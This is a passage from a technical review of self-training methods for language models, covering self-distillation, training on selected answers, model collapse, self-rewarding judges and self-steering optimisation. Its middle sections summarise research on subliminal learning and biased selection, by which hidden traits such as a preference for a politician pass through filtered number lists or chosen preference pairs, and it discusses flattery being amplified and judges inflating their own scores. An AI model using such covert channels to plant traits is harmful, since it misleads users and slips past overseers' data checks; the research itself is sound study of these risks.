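Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, looked at models that write long lines of reasoning. They trained five such models on mathematics problems, with a full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. Average accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell for all five, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Training answers stopped at 4,096 tokens, while test answers could run to 38,912, so the models might simply have lost the habit of thinking at length. A comparison on Qwen3-1.7B shows that this cannot be the only cause:

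| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| 8B teacher without the solution | 39.2 |
| 8B teacher with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the model as teacher, with the solution | 30.8 |

All three trained models had the same token limit. The larger teacher helped until the solution went into its prompt.

Kaur and colleagues identify a likely mechanism at the token level. A reasoning model often writes words such as "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another approach. A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives these words low probabilities, and training makes the student less likely to write them. In one answer that eventually reached the correct result, the solution-informed teacher gave the word "but" a log-ratio of −12.70 where the student was correcting itself. After training with the larger, solution-informed teacher,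 the student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens.

Kaur and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. But giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, which fits the explanation. Turning off the reasoning mode during training also avoided the damage for Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy was 59.1% before training and 59.0% after. Wang and colleagues found something similar with SDPO, which normally leaves the reasoning tokens out of the loss. Including them cut the AIME score after mathematics training from 56.42 to 38.13, but helped on tool use, where the reasoning is short.

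Together, the two studies also cast doubt on SDPO's early success in mathematics. Kaur and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solves about 80% of AIME problems when it can write 38,912 tokens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same model started at 32.71%. The most likely reason is that a shorter token limit cut off many answers. If so, much of the rise to 56.42% may have come from the model learning to finish sooner. Kaur and colleagues found this pattern in their own tests, where self-distilled models matched or beat the originals at limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but lost the advantage as the limit rose.

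The same distinction may explain why SDFT helped Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions. The model's answers to these questions averaged a little over 4,000 tokens, and clinical questions probably depend more on knowledge than on a long search for a solution. Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning, which is what Shenfeld and colleagues proposed SDFT for, but their results are a reason to avoid full worked solutions in the teacher's prompt when a model needs to reason at length.

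### Limiting the teacher's influence

If the full teacher is too strong a target, an obvious remedy is to move only part of the way towards it. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, do this separately for each token. Let $P$ be the student's next-token distribution and $T$ the teacher's. For each possible token $v$, the log-ratio $\eta(v) = \log(T(v)/P(v))$ measures how much the demonstration favours it. The method looks for the target distribution $Q$ that is closest to the student while its average log-ratio reaches a set level $\gamma$, called the information budget. When the student does not already meet the budget, the solution is

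$$Q(v) \;\propto\; P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}$$

The budget determines $\lambda$, which the method finds by bisection. At $\lambda = 0$ the target is the student, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the teacher, as in ordinary SDFT. The target has the same form as the policy that SDFT's derivation would give if $\beta$ were kept, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

In the weather example, the full teacher has an average log-ratio of 0.41. With a budget of 0.20, $\lambda$ is roughly 0.75. The target then assigns probabilities of 0.49 to "history", 0.40 to "forecast" and 0.11 to the rest, so the student still moves towards "history", but less than under SDFT.

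Small steps can still add up to a large change, because each one starts from the latest student. Khamis and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, which penalises distance from a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,P)$$

For a fixed target $Q$, this loss is lowest when the student equals $(Q + \mu P_{\mathrm{base}})/(1+\mu)$, a weighted average of the target and the original model. This anchor limits the student's total distance from the original model, while the information budget limits only the size of each step.

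Khamis and colleagues tested four models on two tasks. iSDFT learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of the eight model-task combinations and matched it in the eighth. On the SDFT paper's benchmarks of earlier abilities, 73% of iSDFT's scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. Because of concerns that self-distillation harms reasoning, they also added ten benchmarks in mathematics and coding, and iSDFT brought the largest average improvement on each.

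These results suggest that SDFT's full-strength target is often stronger than necessary. A partial step towards the teacher does not solve the problem that Kaur and colleagues describe, however, because it still lowers the probability of a word like "wait" whenever the teacher strongly disfavours it. A more direct approach is to leave such words out of the loss. Kaur and colleagues note that recent versions of OPSD, another self-distillation method, do this to keep training stable.

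## Training on the model's own selected answers

In self-distillation, the teacher needs a demonstration in its prompt. A developer who has no demonstration but can recognise a good answer can instead let the model try each problem several times and train it on the successful attempts, which is self-imitation in the original sense.

### One algorithm with different selectors

A round has four steps:

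1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score the answers with a selector and discard those that fail.
3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with the SFT loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

The published methods differ mainly in how they select answers. Oh and colleagues, who introduced self-imitation, used the reward from the agent's environment to select actions. Their loss for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is $-\log\pi(a|s)\,\max(0, R-V(s))$, where $R$ is the reward that followed and $V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward from $s$.

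For language models, STaR (2022) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) use a checker to keep only the lines of reasoning that reach a correct final answer. ReST and RAFT (both 2023) score answers with a reward model. ReST keeps answers that score above a threshold, and RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of several samples. Without a checker or a reward model, a developer can keep the answers on which most samples agree.

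Selecting answers by vote can train the model on its own mistakes. If 30% of the samples give the correct answer and 40% share the same wrong one, the vote selects the wrong one. A checker instead errs by accepting correct answers reached by bad reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random every time has a 90% chance of giving at least one correct answer in eight samples.

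### Why copying selected answers raises the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, adapt an older argument from reinforcement learning to explain why this works. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the answers, and let $R$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The expected reward of a new policy is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\,R(x,y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)R(x,y)\right]$$

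The inequality holds because $z \ge 1+\log z$ for every positive $z$, with equality at $z=1$. Rejected answers contribute nothing to the right-hand side, and only its $\log\pi_\theta$ term depends on the parameters, so maximising that side is the same as SFT on the accepted answers. At the start of a round the two policies are equal, so the two sides are equal too. If training then raises the right-hand side, the expected reward must also rise above its starting value.

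Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. After an exact round, it would give only its correct answers, in their original proportions, so its success rate would be 100%. The bound guarantees only $0.3\,(1+\log(1/0.3)) = 0.66$, because it loosens as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy after this round is the closest always-correct policy from the previous section, so selection avoids the extra movement that a demonstration-informed teacher usually causes.

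Selection works less well when the reward depends partly on luck. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability has an average reward of 0.75. The reliable action accounts for two-thirds of its successes, so SFT on those successes gives that action a probability of 2/3. The average reward rises to about 0.83, still below the optimum of 1, because the method never learns from failures. Each further round, if exact, would double the odds of choosing the reliable action, raising the reward to 0.90 and then 0.94.

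Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to accepted answers that the changing policy has come to favour. It finds the optimal policy in the two-action example. They also used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 selected reasoning examples. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for SFT on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The examples came from Google's Gemini, so the experiment did not test training on a model's own answers.

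*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that dropping failed answers keeps the policy close to the model that wrote them, which limits how much it can improve before the developer has to sample again. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that methods of this kind tend to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

### Hard problems drop out

The selector also changes which problems the model learns from. With eight samples, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a $1-0.7^8 = 94\%$ chance of at least one correct answer.

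| Success rate per sample | Chance of a correct answer in eight samples | Average number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 7.2 |
| 30% | 94% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the developer keeps every correct answer, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes, on average, 45 times as many training examples as one it solves 2% of the time. With eight samples per problem, keeping at most one correct answer for each reduces the ratio to about seven. The developer could also sample more, but the 2% problem would need about 141 samples for a 94% chance of at least one correct answer.

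Sampling more answers doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. For these problems, STaR shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. As with a self-distillation teacher, the model may then justify the answer after the fact.

### Training without selection

If the selector accepts everything and the samples follow the model's own probabilities, training should change nothing on average, for the reason given in the analysis of SPIN. Yet *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) obtained large gains by training on unchecked answers. The work comes from Apple, and from a different group than the one that developed Self-Rewarding PPO.

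They sampled one program for each of about 10,000 competition problems, removed only empty replies and single-line stubs, and ran ordinary SFT on the rest. When sampling, they altered the model's probabilities by changing the temperature $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling, and usually also by removing unlikely tokens. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench v6 programming problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

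| Model | One attempt, before | After | Five attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Better sampling settings at test time do not seem to explain the gains. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct before this training, its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. For all four Qwen models, the gain was larger with five attempts than with one, so training had not simply made the models repeat one solution.

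They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, and at a "fork", several tokens can begin a good solution. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks but causes mistakes at locks.

Suppose that at a lock the right token has a probability of 0.90 and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. At a fork, three good tokens have 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. Truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.85, which is one token at the lock and the three good ones at the fork. A model that learns this truncated distribution can generate at a temperature of 1.5 without making a mistake at the lock. At the fork, the same temperature evens out its probabilities to 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. If the original model used the same temperature and truncation rule, it would choose a wrong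 token at the lock 23% of the time, because the higher temperature raises the wrong tokens' probabilities before truncation.

Correct programs were not necessary for improvement. In one run, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no code. Training on the full set of outputs still raised the score from 42.4% to 48.1%.

The lock-and-fork account does not fully explain that run. A model that exactly copied the distribution sampled at temperature 2 would behave like the original model at twice the temperature, so changing the original's test-time temperature would achieve the same results. The gain must therefore depend on the model copying its samples imperfectly, in a way that happens to help. Zhang and colleagues trained for a single round on programming problems and report broadly stable results in other areas only for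 the 30-billion-parameter models.

### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Over many rounds, more and more answers are lost by chance. If an answer has a probability of 1% and the next model learns from 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If the answer is missing, a model that copied those samples exactly would never give it, and neither would its successors. The average probability of each answer stays the same, but variety disappears. Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse.

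Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next version on that dataset and repeated the process. The later versions predicted real text less well and produced increasingly strange output. When each version's training data included 10% of the original text, the damage was much smaller.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models' error on real text grew when each generation's text replaced the previous training set. The error stopped growing when they instead added the new text to everything collected so far, including the real data. They tested this on small language models trained on short stories, among other kinds of model.

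The 1% example shows why real data helps. If half of every training set is original data, in which the answer has a 1% share, the answer's share of the training set can never fall below 0.5%. These experiments do not show how quickly collapse would occur with a good selector, which adds information in every round. A selector that removes wrong answers still cannot restore a correct one that the model no longer produces.

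### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Model-written data can also carry traits that a reader would not notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They trained a student on the remaining lists. The student started from the same model as the teacher and never saw the system prompt, but after training it named the animal as its favourite more often.

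van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per trait and five training seeds, and confirmed the general finding for Qwen2.5-7B. In an extension to politicians, the model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on lists from a teacher prompted to favour him. After training on lists from an unprompted teacher, it named him in about 0.06%. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish one teacher's lists from an unprompted model's.

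The effect did not hold for every animal or model. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the corresponding lists. Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and no effect for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. The student's first step in imitating the teacher is approximately proportional to $F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the parameters. Since $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ is never negative, the step does not lead away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are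 about. This does not guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. The calculation also applies only indirectly to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits the number of directions in which each part of the network can change. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and did not occur when they trained all the parameters.

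They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. After training with Qwen's default prompt at rank 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same prompt, and in 12.9% when the test used none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the explanation. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all parameters trainable. But more data and penalties on large parameter changes also strengthened the effect at high ranks, so LoRA is not the only cause. Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that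 gave the strongest trait, so their figures show how large the effect can become, not its usual size.

Developers often limit parameter changes during self-training to prevent forgetting. This precaution may make hidden traits easier to pass on, although Feng and colleagues did not test the self-distillation methods discussed earlier.

Data can carry a trait from the teacher that the student does not learn to express, so a weak effect on the student does not show that the data is clean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's prompt even from data that barely changed two Llama 3 students.

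### Selection as a channel

A biased selector can pass on a trait without writing any of the data. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of preference pairs. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it calculates how much a system prompt $s$ shifts a model towards the preferred answer:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,s)}{\pi(y_l|x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}$$

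DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can then give a student the trait described in $s$, even though the student never sees $s$ and the pairs come from an ordinary dataset. A larger $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its reference model, strengthened the transfer. The method selects pairs to transmit a trait, so it does not measure how much bias an ordinary reward model would pass on by accident.

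### When the model's own answers carry a flaw

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers. Training on unselected samples drawn at the model's own probabilities would leave that rate unchanged on average. With a selector, the outcome depends on whether flattering answers pass more often than others. If a reward model accepts 60% of flattering answers and 50% of the others, each round of training that exactly fits the accepted answers multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2, and after ten rounds the rate reaches 61%. If flattery is unrelated to correctness, a checker that looks only at final answers neither raises nor lowers the rate.

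Subliminal learning gives a reason to doubt that removing every answer that shows the flaw is enough, because the remaining answers may still carry the trait. The doubt is strongest when a developer uses a flawed model's filtered answers to train a clean copy of the same starting model. STaR is similar because it restarts from the original model in each round. If the flawed model instead continues training on its own answers, filtering may fail to remove the flaw it already has.

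*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set-up close to selection-based self-training. A biased teacher solves GSM8K problems, the researchers remove wrong answers and explicit mentions of the trait, and a student learns from the remaining reasoning. However, the teacher's bias comes from a system prompt rather than earlier training. None of these experiments puts a model with its own flaw through repeated rounds of selection, or tests whether the real data that prevents collapse would also dilute a hidden trait.

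## Self-steering: the model writes its own preference pairs

A preference pair keeps a worse answer that training on selected answers would discard, so the model can also learn from the difference between the worse answer and a better one. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that training on pairs helped, while adding only their model's best answers to the training data did not.

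A model can produce preference pairs without new human labels by judging several of its own answers. It can also answer a prompt twice, once with an instruction to do well and once with an instruction to do badly. Judging often produces inaccurate pairs, in which the "better" answer is no better. Contrasting instructions usually give more accurate pairs, but the bad answers may be ones the model would never write without the instruction. Self-steering optimisation (SSO) tries to avoid both problems.

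### Judging its own answers

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than those in most of the other experiments. They began with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the resulting model started the next round.

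| | Model 1 (SFT) | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without further training in judging, but most of its skill came from people. Yuan and colleagues had kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings, and training on these examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% before the first round. The wording of the rubric also mattered a lot. With a different five-point rubric, the model without this training agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1%.

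Answers more than doubled in length and these win rates are not length-controlled, so some of the gain may come from length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and the score on ARC, the school science benchmark, fell from 57.51 to 53.13 between the first and third models. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds in one setting and call the results preliminary.

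### How the judgements drift

If the judge does not improve, training can soon stop helping, or the model can start to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the model's judging as well. The model compared pairs of its own judgements, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the winning ones. They also limited length by choosing the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score.

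Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length control. But the model's comparisons of judgements soon became biased. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. When two judgements gave the same score, the model chose the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in those two rounds.

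A model's own answers are also harder to judge than answers by different people, because they tend to be more alike. When Wu and colleagues' final judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the starting model, GPT-4 agreed with its ordering 64.5% of the time, counting each tie as half an agreement.

Self-rewarding can make smaller models worse. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2 at 7 billion parameters and Llama-3 at about the same size. They found that models of this size judged poorly when prompted to give scores, so they ranked five answers by the log-ratio between the current model and the original one, the same kind of score as the coherent reward in Self-Rewarding PPO. Llama-2's average on five benchmarks fell from 49.35 after SFT to 48.00 after one round and 40.08 after two. Llama-3's average hardly changed, going from 80.24 to 80.71.

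The rankings were unstable. The Llama-3 models from before and after the first round ordered only 39% of answer pairs the same way, which is worse than chance. They chose both the same best answer and the same worst answer for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for random rankings.

CREAM uses this disagreement to make training less confident. If $C$ is the share of pairs that two successive models order the same way, the loss for a pair is

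$$C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

When $C$ is above one half, this loss is lowest at a finite gap of $\log(C/(1-C))$ between the two answers' scores, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. At $C = 0.73$ the gap is about 1. Wang and colleagues want to give less weight to pairs whose answers are similar in quality, but their algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts, so it treats these pairs the same as pairs with a clear winner.

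With the repair, Llama-2 no longer declined and finished with an average of 50.51, while Llama-3 rose to 83.37. Rankings from an external reward model, helped by the benchmarks' correct answers, raised Llama-2 to 59.35, so accurate labels helped the weaker model far more than consistent ones did.

Two successive models can also agree on the same mistake. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward is the log-probability that the model already assigns to an answer. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, an exact round of training with a penalty constant of 1 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the wrong answer's probability rises to 69%. In arithmetic experiments, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that rewards from a single model became less accurate during training, increasingly favoured wrong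 answers and remained closely tied to the model's confidence.

Models may prefer their own writing when they judge answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found this bias in 8 of 20 models and the opposite bias in 9. Self-preference should matter less here because both answers in a pair come from the same model. Preferences for longer answers, high scores or the answer shown first can still distort the ranking.

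### Answering under good and bad instructions

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) builds preference pairs without judging the answers. Its method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, adds a short description to the prompt, such as "harmless" for one answer and "harmful" for the other. It automatically labels the answer written under the good description as better. A preference model learns from these pairs and then supplies the reward for PPO.

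The two prompts should differ as little as possible except in the quality the developer wants to change. If the good prompt were also longer or more formal, the preference model could learn to reward length or formality instead.

In one example, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B both helped the user do so, so a judge had no good basis for preferring either. Under the contrasting prompts, one answer warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, and the other encouraged the user to go ahead.

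Yang and colleagues compared their method with one in which the same model judges two ordinary samples. In a second comparison, they kept the contrasting answers but had the model relabel them, which isolates the effect of the labels. They always trained LLaMA-7B, using data written by either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with contrasting prompts and automatic labels.

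| Alternative | Data writer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged ordinary samples | 7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| Judged ordinary samples | 30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Relabelled contrasting answers | 7B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| Relabelled contrasting answers | 30B | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

At 7 billion parameters, the model could follow a contrasting instruction much better than it could judge the result. This advantage largely disappeared at 30 billion. Human annotators rated the method somewhat more favorably than GPT-4 did, and at 30 billion they rated it equal to or slightly better than having the model judge.

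The automatic labels were still far from perfect. On human-labelled harmlessness comparisons, the preference model trained on the 7B model's contrasting answers was right 52.4% of the time, barely above chance, and the one trained on judged samples was right 35.6% of the time.

A single bad example can also mislead when its error differs from the model's. *RLCSD* (2026) uses a related contrast in self-distillation, comparing the model's token probabilities with a correct solution in the prompt and with a wrong one. With one wrong solution, the signal for incorrect answers pointed in the wrong direction 51% of the time. Averaging over several wrong solutions reduced this to under 8%.

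### When the bad answers are too bad

Suppose a model normally writes a thorough answer 30% of the time, a mediocre one 69% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time. When told to do badly, it writes the useless one. DPO on a thorough and a useless answer can reduce the useless answer's probability almost to zero, but this frees only 1% of the probability. If the thorough and mediocre answers gain in proportion to their original probabilities, thorough answers rise from 30% to 30.3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the useless answer's probability to $10^{-12}$ would cut the loss from 0.693 to about 0.10, so training could look successful while the model still usually gave mediocre answers.

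Pairing a thorough answer with a mediocre one would be more useful because the mediocre answer is closer to what the model writes. Rejected answers should be on-policy in this sense. The problem affects RLCD less than DPO, because DPO trains directly on the recorded pairs while RLCD uses PPO, which trains on fresh answers from the policy. But RLCD's preference model must then distinguish answers that are more alike than those it learned from.

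### The four steps of SSO

*Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of the policy, called the data generator, to write preference pairs that are both accurate and close to the policy's normal behaviour.

1. For each prompt $x$, a language model writes a good principle and a bad one. Adding them to the prompt gives $x^+$ and $x^-$.
2. The policy writes a good answer $y^+$ to $x^+$, a bad answer $y^-$ to $x^-$, and a plain answer $y^o$ to the original prompt $x$.
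3. A copy of the policy trains on these three answers and becomes the data generator.
4. The generator writes new answers to $x^+$ and $x^-$. The policy learns from them by DPO, with the answer to $x^+$ marked as better.

The principles are specific to each prompt. When a user asks for three similes in ascending order, the good principle is to find a shared characteristic, explain the choice and give the ordered list. The bad principle is to ignore the request and offer something generic, which a trained assistant would rarely do without being told to.

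Xiang and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, using 8,000 to train the generator and the full set of roughly 60,000 to train the policy. The generator only writes training pairs for the policy and is not needed after the policy is trained.

### The generator's loss

The loss has two halves, $L^+ + L^-$. The half for good answers is

$$L^+ = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^+;\; y^+ \succ y^-) + \gamma\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x^+;\; y^+)$$

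It trains the generator to follow the good principle more reliably, which keeps the pairs accurate. The SFT term, with $\gamma = 0.1$, is meant to stabilise training.

For bad answers, the natural choice would be to mirror this loss and prefer $y^-$ to $y^+$ under the bad principle. But the generator would then become better at writing answers that the policy would never give. Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the bad answer with the plain one:

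$$L^- = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^-;\; y^o \succ y^+) + \gamma\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x^-;\; y^o)$$

Under the bad principle, the generator now learns to answer roughly as the policy does without any principle. In the simile example, the rejected answer might be an ordinary attempt with a thin explanation instead of an irrelevant reply. Plain answers are on-policy by definition, and the preference for $y^o$ over $y^+$ should keep them distinct from the good answers.

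Besides stabilising this half, the small SFT term may help make useless answers rarer under $x^-$. The DPO term compares only plain and good answers, so it can fall just because good answers become rarer, even if useless ones stay as common as before. The SFT term directly raises the probability of plain answers, which must take some probability away from useless ones. The paper does not test $L^-$ without the SFT term.

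If the generator did this perfectly, the last step would closely resemble SPIN. The rejected answer would be the policy's ordinary answer, and the preferred one would be an answer the policy wrote under a good principle, instead of a demonstration. The policy would learn to write such answers without being given the principle.

### Results against the principle-based baseline

The main baseline, principle-based automated alignment, omits the generator. The policy writes answers under the same good and bad principles and trains on them directly with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

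| Starting model | Before | Baseline | SSO | SSO's lead over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-SFT | 20.6 | 29.5 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-SFT | 20.1 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 20.1 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 19.5 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 1.8 |

The instruct models had already had their developers' full alignment training, which may explain the smaller leads. SSO also beat the baseline on every other reported measure for all four models, but often by very little. Its lead was 0.02 to 0.08 points out of 10 on MT-Bench and 0.4 to 2.6 points on GSM8K, where Qwen2-Instruct still ended at 78.5, below its starting score of 81.0.

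One row of the starting scores was probably copied by mistake, since Qwen2-SFT and Llama-3-Instruct have the same length-controlled score, 20.1, and the same raw win rate, 13.2, which is unlikely for two different models. Wu and colleagues give Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled score of 22.9 and a raw win rate of 22.6. If those figures are right, SSO improved the model by 2.7 points instead of 5.5 on the length-controlled measure, and by 6.3 instead of 15.7 on the raw one.

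Qwen2-SFT's row may also be wrong. Xiang and colleagues write that SSO improved the two SFT models by nearly 14% on average, but the scores in their table give a length-controlled gain of 18.7 points. SSO's lead over the baseline is more reliable because it does not depend on the starting scores.

That lead is also smaller than the effect of changing the preference loss. Replacing DPO with IPO raised the baseline's score on Llama-3-SFT from 29.5 to 47.9, well above SSO with DPO. SSO with IPO reached 51.4. Across the four models, SSO with IPO led the baseline by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but on MT-Bench it scored slightly below the baseline for two of them.

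### Which part of the loss helps?

Xiang and colleagues tested each half of the loss on the two Llama models. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the responses to them.

| Version | AlpacaEval, SFT | Arena-Hard, SFT | AlpacaEval, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.5 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| $L^+$ only | 33.6 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 22.8 |
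| $L^-$ only | 32.0 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.4 |
| Both | 35.0 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 25.2 |

Both halves of the loss help on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, only the full loss beats the baseline on both models, and its lead of about two points is similar to the margin of error on each score.

The evidence for the plain answer is clearer. When Xiang and colleagues put the bad answer back into $L^-$, the AlpacaEval score fell from 35.0 to 31.8 for Llama-3-SFT and from 43.0 to 38.6 for Qwen2-SFT. For Llama-3-SFT, this was worse than leaving out $L^-$ entirely.

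In a direct check of the pairs, GPT-4 compared the two answers for 200 prompts, in both orders, and found SSO's pairs at least as accurate as the baseline's. SSO's answers were also more probable under the policy, but the reported probability averages the chosen and rejected answers. It therefore does not show how much the rejected answers improved, and improving them was the purpose of $L^-$.

Another check was to train reward models on the pairs. The one trained on SSO's data scored 80.0 on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, compared with 78.9 for the baseline. The gain came from reasoning, where it scored 88.3 and the baseline scored 81.6. It did slightly worse than the baseline on ordinary and difficult chat.

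### How independent is the model?

Xiang and colleagues describe SSO as working without human annotation or external models. This is true of the preference labels, but the main experiments relied on outside help at several points. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the policies, wrote the principles. Its alignment training already reflected what people consider a good answer, and the principles could pass some of that information to the policy.

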